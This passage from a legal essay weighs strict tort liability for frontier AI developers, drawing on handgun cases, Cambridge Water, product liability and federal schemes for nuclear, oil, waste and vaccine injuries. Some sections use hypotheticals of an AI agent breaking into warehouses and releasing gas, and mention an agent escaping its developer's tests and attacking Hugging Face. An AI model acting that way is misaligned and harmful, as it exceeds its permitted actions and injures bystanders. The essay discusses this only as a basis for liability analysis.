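The two sides also disagreed about how liability would affect the industry, and neither had much evidence. Charter Arms predicted that makers would lose their insurance and have to close or change how they sold guns, but Mentz noted that the company had offered no proof.

### Maryland's rule for "Saturday Night Specials"

Maryland's highest court (then the Court of Appeals, now the Supreme Court of Maryland) did make some gun makers strictly liable in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc.* (1985), though not under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. An armed robber had shot Olen Kelley in the chest at the grocery store where he worked, using a Rohm RG-38S, a cheap revolver from a West German company. Kelley and his wife sued in a Maryland court, and the case moved to federal court, where the judge asked the state's highest court to say what Maryland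 law was.

The court first rejected both of Kelley's theories. It had never applied the abnormally dangerous activity doctrine to a defendant who did not own or occupy land, and the danger of a handgun in a robbery is unrelated to anyone's land. The court also found that the revolver was not defective, because it had fired a bullet where the robber aimed it.

The judges then considered whether to create a new rule. Maryland's statutes let people keep handguns at home and carry them in some circumstances, so the court thought that liability for handguns in general would contradict the legislature's policy. The court reached the opposite conclusion about "Saturday Night Specials", which are small, cheap, badly made handguns. Congress had restricted their import in 1968. The court thought they were too inaccurate and unreliable for police work, sport or self-defense, and that their main value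 was to criminals. It also quoted a magazine report that a salesman for Rohm's American subsidiary had recommended one of its guns to stores near a "ghetto area".

The Supreme Court of Maryland therefore made everyone who sold a Saturday Night Special, from the manufacturer to the retailer, strictly liable to innocent people whom criminals shot with it. The trial judge would first check that the gun had enough of the typical features, and size alone would not be enough. The jury would then decide whether the gun was a Saturday Night Special. A victim's own carelessness was no defense, but a participant in the crime could not recover damages. Because sellers had little reason to expect this liability, the court exempted guns first sold to the public before its ruling took effect, except in Kelley's own case. It left the federal court to decide whether the revolver used to shoot him qualified.

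Although the court called this liability strict, it based its reasoning partly on blame, saying that the seller of a gun meant chiefly for crime is more at fault than the person who gets shot. Strict liability for blasting doesn't depend on blame and applies even when the blaster was careful.

Knoerzer attacked the decision as judicial activism with no basis in the common law. The court had required neither a defect nor a connection to land, and it had discounted the criminal's part in the injury. He also argued that the rule gave makers no incentive to design or market guns carefully, because liability depended only on the type of gun. This last criticism goes too far, since poor materials and unreliability were among the features that put a gun in the category. A maker could therefore avoid liability by building a better gun or by leaving that part of the market. Knoerzer was more convincing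 when he described the ruling as an attempt to end production of these guns through the courts.

### The legislature's answer

The Christian Science Monitor reported that earlier suits against gun makers had failed in nine states, and it correctly predicted a campaign in Maryland's legislature to undo the ruling. In 1986, legislators considered one bill to abolish the new liability and another to make selling a Saturday Night Special a crime, but neither passed.

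Two years later they combined the two ideas. Chapter 533 of the 1988 session laws created a board to list the handguns that dealers could lawfully sell, and banned the manufacture and sale of all others from 1990. It also provided that nobody could be held strictly liable for injuries from another person's criminal use of a firearm, unless they had conspired with that person. In *Halliday v. Sturm, Ruger & Co., Inc.* (2002), the Supreme Court of Maryland confirmed that this overturned the new strict liability from 1985. The statute did not otherwise change negligence law or the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities.

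Gun control opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the law, as the Associated Press' *Maryland to Vote on Handgun Control Law* (1988) reported. The National Rifle Association then spent more than $4 million on a media campaign against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Election Returns*. The Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1989* (1989) records that voters approved the law on November 8, 1988, by 927,947 to 663,424.

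The vote is weak evidence of what Marylanders thought of strict liability. The official ballot title, reprinted in the Maryland Department of Legislative Reference's *1988 Proposed Amendments to the Constitution of Maryland and the Handgun Referendum* (1988), described the ban and the board but did not mention the limit on lawsuits. Many who voted to protect gun makers from *Kelley* claims probably thought they were voting only for gun control.

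Maryland's judges became more cautious afterward. In 2002, the Supreme Court of Maryland refused to hold a gun maker liable after a three-year-old shot himself with his father's pistol, which had no childproof lock. The court said it would respect the choice of legislators, who had repeatedly debated such devices and chosen other measures. The District of Columbia made the makers of some assault weapons strictly liable by statute, and Congress gave the gun industry a liability shield in 2005.

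### When a user misuses an AI model

No court appears to have applied the handgun cases to an AI developer. Those cases would most help a developer whose customer had committed a crime. Suppose the customer in the ammonia case is an extortionist instead of a software firm, and orders the agent to break into the warehouse and release the gas. The third limit from *Perkins* would defeat the neighbor's claim, and section 522 would not clearly change that result.

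The developer could not so easily claim that crime is unforeseeable. If it tested the model for hacking ability before release, it had plainly considered the risk of hacking.

The distinction between sale and use depends on how the developer supplies the model. With an open-weight release, the extortionist runs the model on his own machines, and the developer is much like a gun maker after a sale. If he rents the agent instead, the developer's computers carry out every step of the break-in, and the developer may be able to monitor him and cut off his access. The neighbor could then argue that the developer is taking part in the use. But the more easily the developer could have stopped the extortionist, the stronger Posner's objection from *Indiana Harbor* becomes.

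The 1985 Maryland ruling would not help her much, even as an example for judges elsewhere, because it covered only products whose chief use is crime. An AI model adapted and advertised for fraud might qualify, but general-purpose models have far more lawful uses than handguns do. Judges who worried that strict liability would spread to rolling pins would also worry about it spreading to programming tools and search engines.

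### When nobody misuses it

In the original ammonia case, the software firm asked only for a faster database. No criminal came between the developer and the neighbor, so that ground for rejecting strict liability largely does not apply. Under section 522, carelessness by the warehouse or the software firm would not excuse the developer, but under Louisiana's rule it might, if such carelessness often contributes to these accidents. The developer would also argue that it only supplied the agent and the firm used it. The neighbor would answer that nobody at the firm chose to attack the warehouse.

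If the agent escapes during the developer's own tests, as in the Hugging Face attack, the distinction between sale and use favors the victim, because the developer is running the agent and has not sold it. A plaintiff could cite the Seventh Circuit, which accepted that using a handgun, unlike selling one, would fit the doctrine.

The land requirement, by contrast, does not depend on who misused what. A court that still followed Maryland's 1985 reasoning could reject the neighbor's claim in all of these situations, because the danger from an agent that travels over the internet has little to do with where the developer's computers are.

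Courts could also reject any of these claims out of deference to legislatures, though that argument has less support here than it did for guns. Judges in the handgun cases could point to statutes and constitutional provisions that protected or regulated private gun ownership. Legislatures have only begun to regulate frontier models, so it is harder to argue that strict liability would contradict existing policy. But the Fifth Circuit also objected to a federal court restructuring an industry under state law, and a judge who shared that view could dismiss the neighbor's claim without deciding whether anyone had misused the agent.

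## Should courts or legislatures create new strict liability?

The judges who rejected the handgun claims thought legislators should decide whether gun makers pay for shootings. Their argument was about institutional competence, meaning which branch is better equipped and entitled to make a given rule. A judge can believe that AI developers ought to be strictly liable and still think the legislature should decide.

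### The tannery at Sawston

The House of Lords' *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993) is a standard statement of that position. Eastern Counties Leather, a tannery near Cambridge, England, used a solvent called PCE to degrease pelts. Until 1976 its workers regularly spilled small amounts on the concrete floor. At least 3,200 liters sank into the chalk underneath, and groundwater carried some of it 1.3 miles to a public water supply borehole. In 1983 a chemist from the water company's laboratory found PCE in his own tap water. The water company had to develop a new source, and an appeals court ordered the tannery to pay it just over £1 million plus interest, whether or not the tannery had been careless.

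The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed. Lord Goff held that a defendant is liable under *Rylands*, the reservoir case, only for a kind of damage it could have foreseen, and nobody at the tannery could have foreseen this. He also declined to turn *Rylands* into a general rule of strict liability for ultrahazardous operations, as American courts seemed to be doing. He thought Parliament should ordinarily impose such liability, because a statute can specify the activities and set precise criteria, so that people "know where they stand". In 1970 England's Law Commission, an official law-reform body, had expressed serious misgivings about any test based on a general idea of "especially dangerous" activity. Goff reasoned that if the Commission would not recommend a statute on that basis, judges should be even more reluctant to act.

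These remarks don't bind American courts, and part of the reasoning applies poorly to AI. Goff saw less need for judges to act because Parliament and international bodies were already writing detailed pollution laws, whereas American legislatures have done much less about frontier models. Goff also accepted strict liability in some cases, and called the storage of chemicals in large quantities an almost classic case for it.

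### How product makers became strictly liable

American judges have created strict liability on a large scale without legislation. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a soda bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. California's highest court upheld her award because the jury could infer that the bottler had been negligent. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win but wrote separately that the bottler should be liable even without negligence. One of his reasons, which Ramakrishnan quotes, was that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does.

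Traynor's view became California law nineteen years later in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a man hit in the head by a piece of wood that flew out of a power tool. Traynor wrote the opinion, which held manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. The American Law Institute soon put a similar rule into section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts, and courts in most states adopted it.

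This history makes it hard to argue that courts should never create strict liability. It is a weaker precedent for frontier AI, because the plaintiff in *Greenman* still had to prove a defect, and courts had already spent decades making it easier to sue the makers of food and other goods. Product injuries were also frequent and mostly small, so judges could see how a new rule worked and correct it.

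### Information

Legislators can hold hearings, commission studies and question insurers, while a judge mostly hears from two sides about one accident. For frontier AI, the judge would have to decide how much danger remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and the models may have changed by the time of trial. Weil, the University of Houston law professor, would have courts extend strict liability if the evidence persuades them that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, but that would be a strange issue to try in a lawsuit over a much smaller accident.

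But most of the relevant information is inside the companies, and a plaintiff can demand documents and question employees under oath. In one suit that Ramakrishnan describes, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Ramakrishnan also warns that many outside experts used to work for the developers or depend on them for access to models, which is a problem for legislators as much as for courts.

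The reply works better for negligence than for strict liability. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness has less reason to look for evidence of it. But the hope of punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, preserves some of the incentive.

### Numerical lines

The tannery case also illustrates how regulators can set and revise numerical limits, which a judge deciding a tort case could hardly do. From 1985, British water suppliers could not lawfully supply drinking water with more than 1 microgram of PCE per liter. A 1989 regulation raised the limit to 10 micrograms.

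An AI statute could apply only above a stated amount of computing power or spending, but a judge would have to describe the dangerous activity in words. Ramakrishnan asks where the line would fall between a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, and one that finds flaws in simple code. He doubts that anyone could draw it without making the judgments about risk and justification that negligence law already requires.

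Numerical thresholds go out of date, though. A threshold based on computing power will miss an equally dangerous model trained with less computing power until the legislature revises it or lets an agency do so. A judge applying a general standard can impose liability for a danger that nobody thought to list.

### Packages of rules

A court that imposes strict liability mostly decides who pays whom. A legislature can add a cap on damages, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, as Congress has done in various combinations for other industries. It can also make exceptions for particular victims. Britain's Water Industry Act 1991 makes water suppliers strictly liable for escapes from their mains but excludes damage to gas mains because, according to the British property magazine Estates Gazette, Parliament wanted gas suppliers to insure their own pipes.

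Ramakrishnan suggests AI-specific additions that he considers beyond the "competence and legitimacy of the courts". A developer that harmed someone might owe extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the incident itself, or if it had not hired independent investigators to look for such risks. Directors who had not hired such investigators might be personally liable after a catastrophe.

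A package can also leave victims worse off, because an industry will usually want something in return for accepting liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to copying the cap on liability for nuclear accidents. He thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate people, but not if it is to make developers prevent catastrophes. Courts can also create small packages. When Maryland's judges made sellers of Saturday Night Specials liable, they included exemptions and a rule about the victim's conduct.

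### Democratic authority

Strict liability could raise the price of AI models for everyone or keep some of them off the market. Voters can remove legislators who make the wrong decision about whether to impose it, but they cannot remove federal judges and have limited control over state judges.

Defenders of the courts answer that legislators can overturn court rulings, as Maryland's did with their court's gun ruling. Refusing to extend liability is also a choice, since it leaves the neighbor in the ammonia case to bear the cost of her own injuries under a negligence rule that judges largely created.

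Legislatures may also fail to act, or act for whoever is best organized. Porcaro, who would welcome a state statute, complains that legislatures appear "incapable of basic action". AI developers know that a liability bill would affect them, and they can hire lobbyists. The people who will be injured in a future accident don't yet know that they will be. A company that loses in court therefore has good reason to ask for a new statute, while a ruling for the company may produce no organized opposition. This imbalance could lead a legislature to override a ruling that most voters liked, so the power to override courts is an imperfect form of democratic control.

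### Advance notice

Companies can read a statute before it takes effect and then buy insurance, change their plans or leave the business. When a court announces a new common-law rule, it usually applies the rule to the defendant in that case, who has already acted. In Cambridge Water, the tannery's spills came before the water regulations. Lord Goff observed that even the pollution laws then under discussion would not make companies pay for "historic pollution", and he thought it would be strange if the common law did.

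A court can give companies more notice by applying a new rule mainly to later conduct, as Maryland's court did. Frontier developers also have a weaker complaint than the tannery, because they already know about the danger. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. An accident of that kind would be foreseeable even if the liability rule were new. The developer's insurer might still have a fair complaint, because it set its premium assuming the developer would be liable only for negligence.

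### Waiting for an accident

Courts cannot create a rule until somebody sues over a harm. This delay mattered little for exploding bottles, but the first big AI case could follow a catastrophe. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction. A lesser disaster might still bankrupt the developer or leave the courts unable to function.

His solution is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. He calculates that if a thousand such near misses happen for every uninsurable catastrophe, the awards could make developers take account of harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable amount. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to ten times that amount.

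The plan would require a court to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil accepts that researchers still need to develop methods for this. The plan would also face constitutional limits, because the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful, so a court could not multiply a small award by a thousand.

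Legislatures can act before an accident happens, which is their clearest advantage over courts in dealing with catastrophic risks. But they often act only after one, and in a state with no statute, judges have to decide whether to impose strict liability.

### Weil, Ball and Ramakrishnan

Weil is the most prominent advocate of the judicial route, and writes that courts "can and should" treat the creation of powerful, poorly understood AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He concedes that "a mechanical application of existing doctrine" would probably not lead there. He argues that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that it plainly isn't common usage, so the dispute would be over whether a highly significant risk remains despite reasonable care. He thinks the evidence supports finding such a risk. But he calls putting any software project in this category a substantial innovation,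 though he considers it faithful to the reasons for the category.

Weil's proposal also depends on the other branches of government. Regulators would have to estimate the worst harm a system might do before they could set insurance requirements, and governments would need treaties to enforce judgments against foreign developers. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring government approval for AI models, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

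Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House on AI, warns against making AI policy through tort suits. He observes that judges, juries and scholars built modern strict liability largely without a legislative vote, and he thinks they could extend it to AI in the same way. He argues that developers who only defend the status quo are taking the biggest risk, because only a statute can undo a bad ruling. He has suggested that developers accept a regulator, or recognized safety standards, in return for protection from lawsuits.

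Ball has also suggested a system in which AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developers and business customers. Such contracts could provide for injured outsiders, but the neighbor in the ammonia case would have no part in the negotiation. Ball says the system would probably not cover catastrophes.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop negligence law step by step and leave unchanged the rules on strict liability for dangerous activities. He notes that the main doctrinal obstacles, such as the common-usage requirement and the reluctance to hold sellers liable, bind only judges. Legislators could make certain AI capabilities subject to strict liability, though he thinks the case for doing so is weak. Some economists would offset the burden of strict liability by subsidizing activities that benefit the public. Courts cannot create these subsidies, and Ramakrishnan treats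 their absence as a reason for judges not to expand strict liability.

He has become less confident in tort law since 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that it was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he writes that they are emerging, and that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before any harm occurs. In a 2025 paper, Ramakrishnan and Ball treat gathering better information about the risks as a chief task of such regulation. All three men, then, think courts cannot manage the worst dangers alone. They disagree mainly about what judges should do in the meantime.

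### The American Law Institute's project

A judge facing a new claim with no statute to apply may soon be able to consult principles on civil liability for AI from the American Law Institute, whose governing council approved the project in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor who leads the drafting, said the project will not be a Restatement because there were not yet enough cases to restate (American Law Institute, *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

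The Institute is therefore writing "Principles", which it addresses mainly to legislatures, agencies and private organizations, but sometimes to courts when an area has little established law. The project deals with bodily injury and property damage, the same harms the abnormally dangerous activity doctrine covers.

The American Law Institute does not appear to have approved any text yet. Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), a law firm's account of an interview with Geistfeld, reported in May that the project was still in development but that preliminary drafts were already influencing lawyers and academics. It also predicted that courts would face these issues long before a final volume appeared. The Institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 26, 2026. Only members and participants can see the drafts.

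Section 402A shows how much influence the Institute can have. A state judge who wanted to adopt Traynor's rule after 1965 could cite the section, and each court that did so made the next decision easier. Principles carry less weight than a Restatement because they recommend rules instead of summarizing what courts already do. But a judge with no closer precedent might still cite them for or against strict liability.

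Judges from four federal appeals courts are listed as participants in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, so some judges will know the arguments at first hand. One of the four courts is the Seventh Circuit, which decided *Indiana Harbor*. The list also includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

The American Law Institute's final text seems unlikely to recommend strict liability for frontier AI as a whole. *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, names Ramakrishnan as the second lead drafter. It also summarizes an article in which Geistfeld argues that supporters of strict liability for companies selling AI overlook how much it would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. Neither man's articles represent the Institute's position, and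 its members could reject a draft.

Legislators may not welcome the result, whatever it is. ATRA's *American Law Institute*, a critique from a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, accuses the Institute of inventing new liability while claiming to restate the law. The Institute's outgoing president complained in its *ALI Reporter* (2026) that opponents of one project had organized "unfair attacks" in several state legislatures.

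### A $5 billion accident

Suppose the agent in the ammonia case breaks into 200 cold-storage warehouses that run the same control software, all in a state with no AI liability statute. The losses come to $5 billion. Deaths and injuries account for $2.5 billion, and damaged buildings and spoiled food for $1 billion. The remaining $1.5 billion is income that nearby businesses lost while the police kept the surrounding areas closed, although the gas damaged nothing they owned. The developer has $2 billion in assets and $500 million in insurance.

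The trial judge could rule that running such agents is abnormally dangerous. If the ruling survived appeal and the victims proved causation, the developer would owe $3.5 billion for the physical harm, however careful it had been. The businesses would probably get nothing for their lost income. The state's highest court could extend the doctrine to cover that loss, but it would then be making two new rules in one case.

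A court could also order the developer to stop running the agent without better safeguards, if the plaintiffs showed that the danger was continuing. Punitive damages would be harder to get, because they generally require proof of something worse than ordinary carelessness, and this developer had tested its agent for months.

Even after winning, the victims would have claims of $3.5 billion, but only $2.5 billion would be available to pay them. The developer would probably file for bankruptcy, which would pause the lawsuits. If the victims were the only creditors and shared the money in proportion to their losses, they would receive about 71 cents on the dollar. Lenders with a claim on the company's data centers might take their share first. A company as rich as Google could pay the whole $3.5 billion.

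The court could not fill the gap by taxing AI developers uninvolved in the accident or by drawing on the state treasury. It also could not go back and require the developer to have bought more insurance. It could not set a computing threshold or an insurance requirement for the rest of the industry, although other developers would probably change their plans after the ruling.

The appeals might take years. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take bigger risks during that time, because only a very profitable new model could save it. A regulator with the right powers could supervise the company in the meantime, but a judge hearing claims for damages usually could not.

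After an accident, a legislature could vote money for the victims. But if it tried to make the developer strictly liable retroactively, the developer would challenge the law as unconstitutional. Courts have more freedom to impose liability retroactively because they often apply a new common-law rule to the case that produced it.

An earlier statute might have helped or hurt the victims. If it had extended liability to lost income, required $1 billion in insurance and created a $2 billion fund paid for by the industry, the full $5 billion would have been available. If it had instead capped the developer's liability at $1.5 billion and created no fund, the victims would have received $1 billion less than under the judge's ruling.

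## Federal strict liability statutes as models

Congress has created compensation schemes for nuclear accidents, oil spills, hazardous waste and vaccine injuries. Each combines liability rules with some mix of caps, compulsory insurance and industry funding. Most published proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear scheme.

### Nuclear accidents

In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees money for victims but limits how much the industry can lose.

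Each nuclear plant's owner must buy the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell at a reasonable price. That is currently $500 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more damage, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. These contributions are called retrospective premiums because the owners pay them only after an accident. The pool has 95 reactors, so it could raise about $15 billion.

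A 5 percent surcharge could bring the total to about $16.3 billion, the cap on the industry's liability. If damages exceed that cap, Congress must review the accident and decide how to compensate the remaining victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the act does not specify where the money would come from.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the act as imposing strict liability on reactor operators, but the act does so only indirectly. Title 42 of the U.S. Code leaves most questions of liability to the law of the state where the accident happens, and a victim may have to prove negligence. This changes if the commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To do so, it must find that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material has escaped the site and that people or property outside have suffered, or probably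 will suffer, substantial damage. No court can review its decision.

The declaration triggers waivers that the commission requires in the plants' insurance policies and indemnity agreements. Under the U.S. Code, these waivers can stop the operator from arguing that it was careful or that the victim was careless. They can also stop it from relying on a filing deadline if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The operator can still argue that the victim failed to limit the damage or caused the accident on purpose, and the victim must still prove causation. Congress used contracts to make strict liability possible without rewriting each state's tort law.

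The commission decided that even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Insurers still quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private insurance available at the time. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well the retrospective premiums would work.

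The operator's coverage also protects anyone else who might be liable, such as the company that designed the reactor. Victims can therefore collect from one source without working out which company was at fault. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists accidents caused by theft or sabotage as covered, so a criminal's involvement would not defeat a claim as it did in the handgun cases.

The scheme has a gap that any AI statute with a numerical threshold could share. Operators owe no retrospective premiums for reactors below 100 megawatts. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors. The plant could generate 462 megawatts, but a single policy of at most $74 million would cover all six. A law that counted computing power model by model could likewise miss a developer running many models just below the threshold.

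### Oil spills

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker ran aground in Alaska. The "responsible party", usually the owner or operator of the ship or facility, must pay to remove the oil and compensate people for damaged property and lost income. A fishing crew that loses a season's income can recover even if the oil never touched its boat. The common-law doctrine would normally exclude that loss. However, the doctrine covers bodily injury, which the act does not.

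The act defines liability by adopting the standard in section 311 of the earlier Clean Water Act, and the definition does not use the word "strict". In a rule on liability limits, the Coast Guard quotes a congressional report saying that courts had repeatedly found this standard to be "strict, joint and several".

A responsible party can avoid liability by proving that the sole cause of the spill was an act of God, an act of war, or an outsider's conduct. To blame an outsider, it must also show that it took due care and guarded against foreseeable interference. Its employees and contractors do not count as outsiders. If an AI statute copied this defense, a developer probably could not blame an extortionist who had rented its AI agent, because the extortionist would be a customer acting under a contract.

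For an offshore facility, the act caps damages but not the cost of removing the oil. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) raised the offshore damages cap from $137,659,500 to $167,806,900 to account for inflation. A company loses the cap if it, an employee or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or the violation of a federal safety rule. It can also lose the cap by failing to report the spill or refusing to help with the cleanup.

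After a large spill, victims can recover some of their losses without proving fault, but they may have to prove it to recover most of them. BP gave up the liability cap, then $75 million, after its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, and it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. In 2014, a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent.

Offshore operators must prove that they can pay for a spill, usually by showing between $35 million and $150 million in insurance or other resources. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay victims when the responsible party cannot or has reached its liability cap. The fund's long-standing limit is $1 billion per spill. It held $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

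A tax of 9 cents per barrel supplied most of that money. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired at the end of 2025. Congress has let it lapse and revived it several times since 1994, according to The Tax Adviser. An AI fund that depended on a temporary tax could also lose revenue when the tax lapsed.

### Hazardous waste

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA) makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste. The government can pursue a site's current owner or operator, whoever owned or operated it when the dumping happened, the companies that arranged to dispose of their waste there, and the haulers who chose the site. Any one of them may have to pay for the whole cleanup unless it can show a reasonable way to divide the harm. A company that pays for the whole cleanup can then sue the others for their shares.

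CERCLA's defenses are much like those for oil spills, but the statute also applies to dumping that took place before it became law. Congress thus made companies pay for historic pollution, which Lord Goff, in the tannery case, thought it would be strange for judges to do.

Even so, Congress left judges to develop much of the liability scheme. To get the bill passed, its sponsors removed language that would have expressly made liability strict and joint and several. The final text adopts the standard in section 311 of the Clean Water Act, which courts had already interpreted as strict. Judges then worked out how to apply joint and several liability to waste sites. Legislators can therefore enact strict liability and still leave courts to decide who is liable and for how much.

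The courts have also narrowed the statute. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that Shell did not "arrange" for disposal merely by selling a pesticide to a distributor it knew would spill some. Like the gun makers, an AI developer sued under a similar law would argue that it sold a useful product and that its customer did the damage.

CERCLA covers cleanup costs and damage to natural resources such as rivers and wildlife. It does not compensate neighbors who get sick or whose houses lose value, so they must sue under state law. Cleanup costs at an ordinary site have no cap. Natural resource damages are capped at $50 million, but a company can lose that cap through willful misconduct or a knowing safety violation.

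When nobody responsible can pay, the federal Superfund can cover the cleanup. Taxes on chemicals and a tax of 18 cents per barrel of oil help finance it. The government can also require companies to carry insurance against future cleanups, but has rarely done so.

### Vaccine injuries

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 sends most claims to a federal fund instead of the manufacturer. Congress acted because lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The petitioner does not have to prove negligence or a defect, which is why lawyers call the program "no-fault compensation".

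The most distinctive part of the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act is a table that matches vaccines with injuries and time periods. If a listed injury appears within the listed period, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove some other cause to avoid paying. Someone with an unlisted injury has to prove causation. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can revise the table as the medical evidence changes.

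The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. The program pays medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It pays $250,000 for a death. These amounts have lost much of their value because Congress did not link them to inflation.

A person must normally go through the program before suing a manufacturer. Someone who rejects the result can still sue, but the act protects manufacturers from claims over unavoidable side effects. The Supreme Court has read it to bar all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

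| | Nuclear accidents | Oil spills (offshore facility) | Hazardous waste | Vaccine injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Insurers, then owners of all large reactors | Owner or operator | Site owners and operators, waste producers, some haulers | Federal fund |
| **Harm covered** | Injury and property damage outside the plant | Oil removal, property, natural resources, lost income | Cleanup and natural resources | Vaccine-related injury or death |
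| **Defenses** | State-law defenses, mostly waived in an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Act of God, war, outsider | Act of God, war, outsider | Another cause; late filing |
| **Cap** | About $16.3 billion per accident | $167.8 million for damages; none for removal | $50 million for natural resources; none for cleanup | $250,000 for pain and suffering; $250,000 for death |
| **Insurance or fund** | $500 million policy per site, plus retrospective premiums | Proof of ability to pay, plus trust fund | Superfund; little compulsory insurance | Fund financed by a tax on doses |
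| **State claims** | State law mostly applies, but as part of a federal claim | States may add liability | Preserved | Limited, and usually only after a petition |

### A $20 billion loss

Suppose an accident causes $20 billion in losses: $8 billion to clean up land and water, $6 billion in damage to private property, $4 billion in lost business income, and $2 billion in losses to injured people.

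If the accident happened at a nuclear reactor, and the courts allowed the whole $20 billion, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million. Retrospective premiums would supply about $15 billion and the surcharge about $750 million. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $3.7 billion. The owner of the failed reactor would lose its plant and contribute about $166 million for that reactor, less than 1 percent of the loss. The owner of a sound reactor in another state would contribute the same amount.

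Victims might have to wait, because the retrospective premiums are capped at $24.7 million per reactor per year. At that rate, the owners would need more than six years to pay. The commission could ask Congress to advance the money, which the owners would repay with interest.

If the loss came from an offshore oil well, the company would pay the full $8 billion for cleanup but only about $168 million of the $10 billion in property damage and lost income. The trust fund could add $1 billion, leaving about $8.8 billion unpaid unless state law provided more. Injured people would have to sue under other laws for their $2 billion. But if the company had caused the spill by violating a federal safety rule, it would owe $18 billion under the act instead of about $8.2 billion.

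At a hazardous waste site, the government could collect the $8 billion cleanup cost from any solvent company on the list of responsible parties. If none were solvent, the Superfund and the state would have to pay or leave some of the waste in place. The victims would bear the other $12 billion unless they won under state law. In New Jersey they could cite *Ventron*, which held that disposing of toxic waste is an abnormally dangerous activity. Elsewhere they might have to prove negligence.

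The nuclear scheme therefore pays victims the most and costs the responsible company the least. A legislator who mainly wants to compensate victims of AI accidents might like that result, but one who wants developers to be more careful would probably prefer the oil or waste rules.

### How well frontier AI fits

Price-Anderson depends on licensing. Operating a commercial reactor requires a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the agency knows where every reactor is and can require each to be insured. Frontier developers do not need a federal license to train a model. Congress could require them to register and buy insurance above a computing threshold, but an open-weight release would still let thousands of unidentified users run the model without coverage.

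Oil and radiation also leave physical evidence. Investigators can often trace a slick to a particular well, and instruments can measure radiation beyond a plant's fence. An AI agent's break-in may look like the work of a human hacker or another company's agent. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. If the model is open-weight, investigators might identify it without learning who ran it.

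CERCLA's rules could help once investigators have identified the companies involved. In the ammonia case, the developer, the software firm and any separate hosting company could be jointly and severally liable to the neighbor. But CERCLA cases usually start with a known site and records of who sent waste there, and a victim who cannot tell which model caused an attack has no comparable records.

A table of injuries would be even harder to write for frontier AI. Doctors can study millions of vaccinated people to learn which reactions to expect and when. The harms people fear from frontier models include attacks on power grids and help with biological weapons. A useful table would have to list such events before there was much evidence about them. A table might work for a narrower group of common injuries, if researchers could establish what causes them.

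The vaccine fund's tax would be easier to copy. Congress could tax computing power or AI subscriptions and use the money to compensate victims. But a flat tax would charge careful and careless developers at the same rate, so it would do little to prevent accidents.

The frontier AI industry also has far fewer companies than the nuclear pool has reactors. If five developers had to raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors would supply, each would owe $3 billion. Google could afford that, but a smaller company might not be able to. AI developers compete directly with each other, whereas many nuclear utilities were local monopolies when the pool began. An AI developer would dislike paying for a rival's accident and might be reluctant to let that rival inspect its safety practices.

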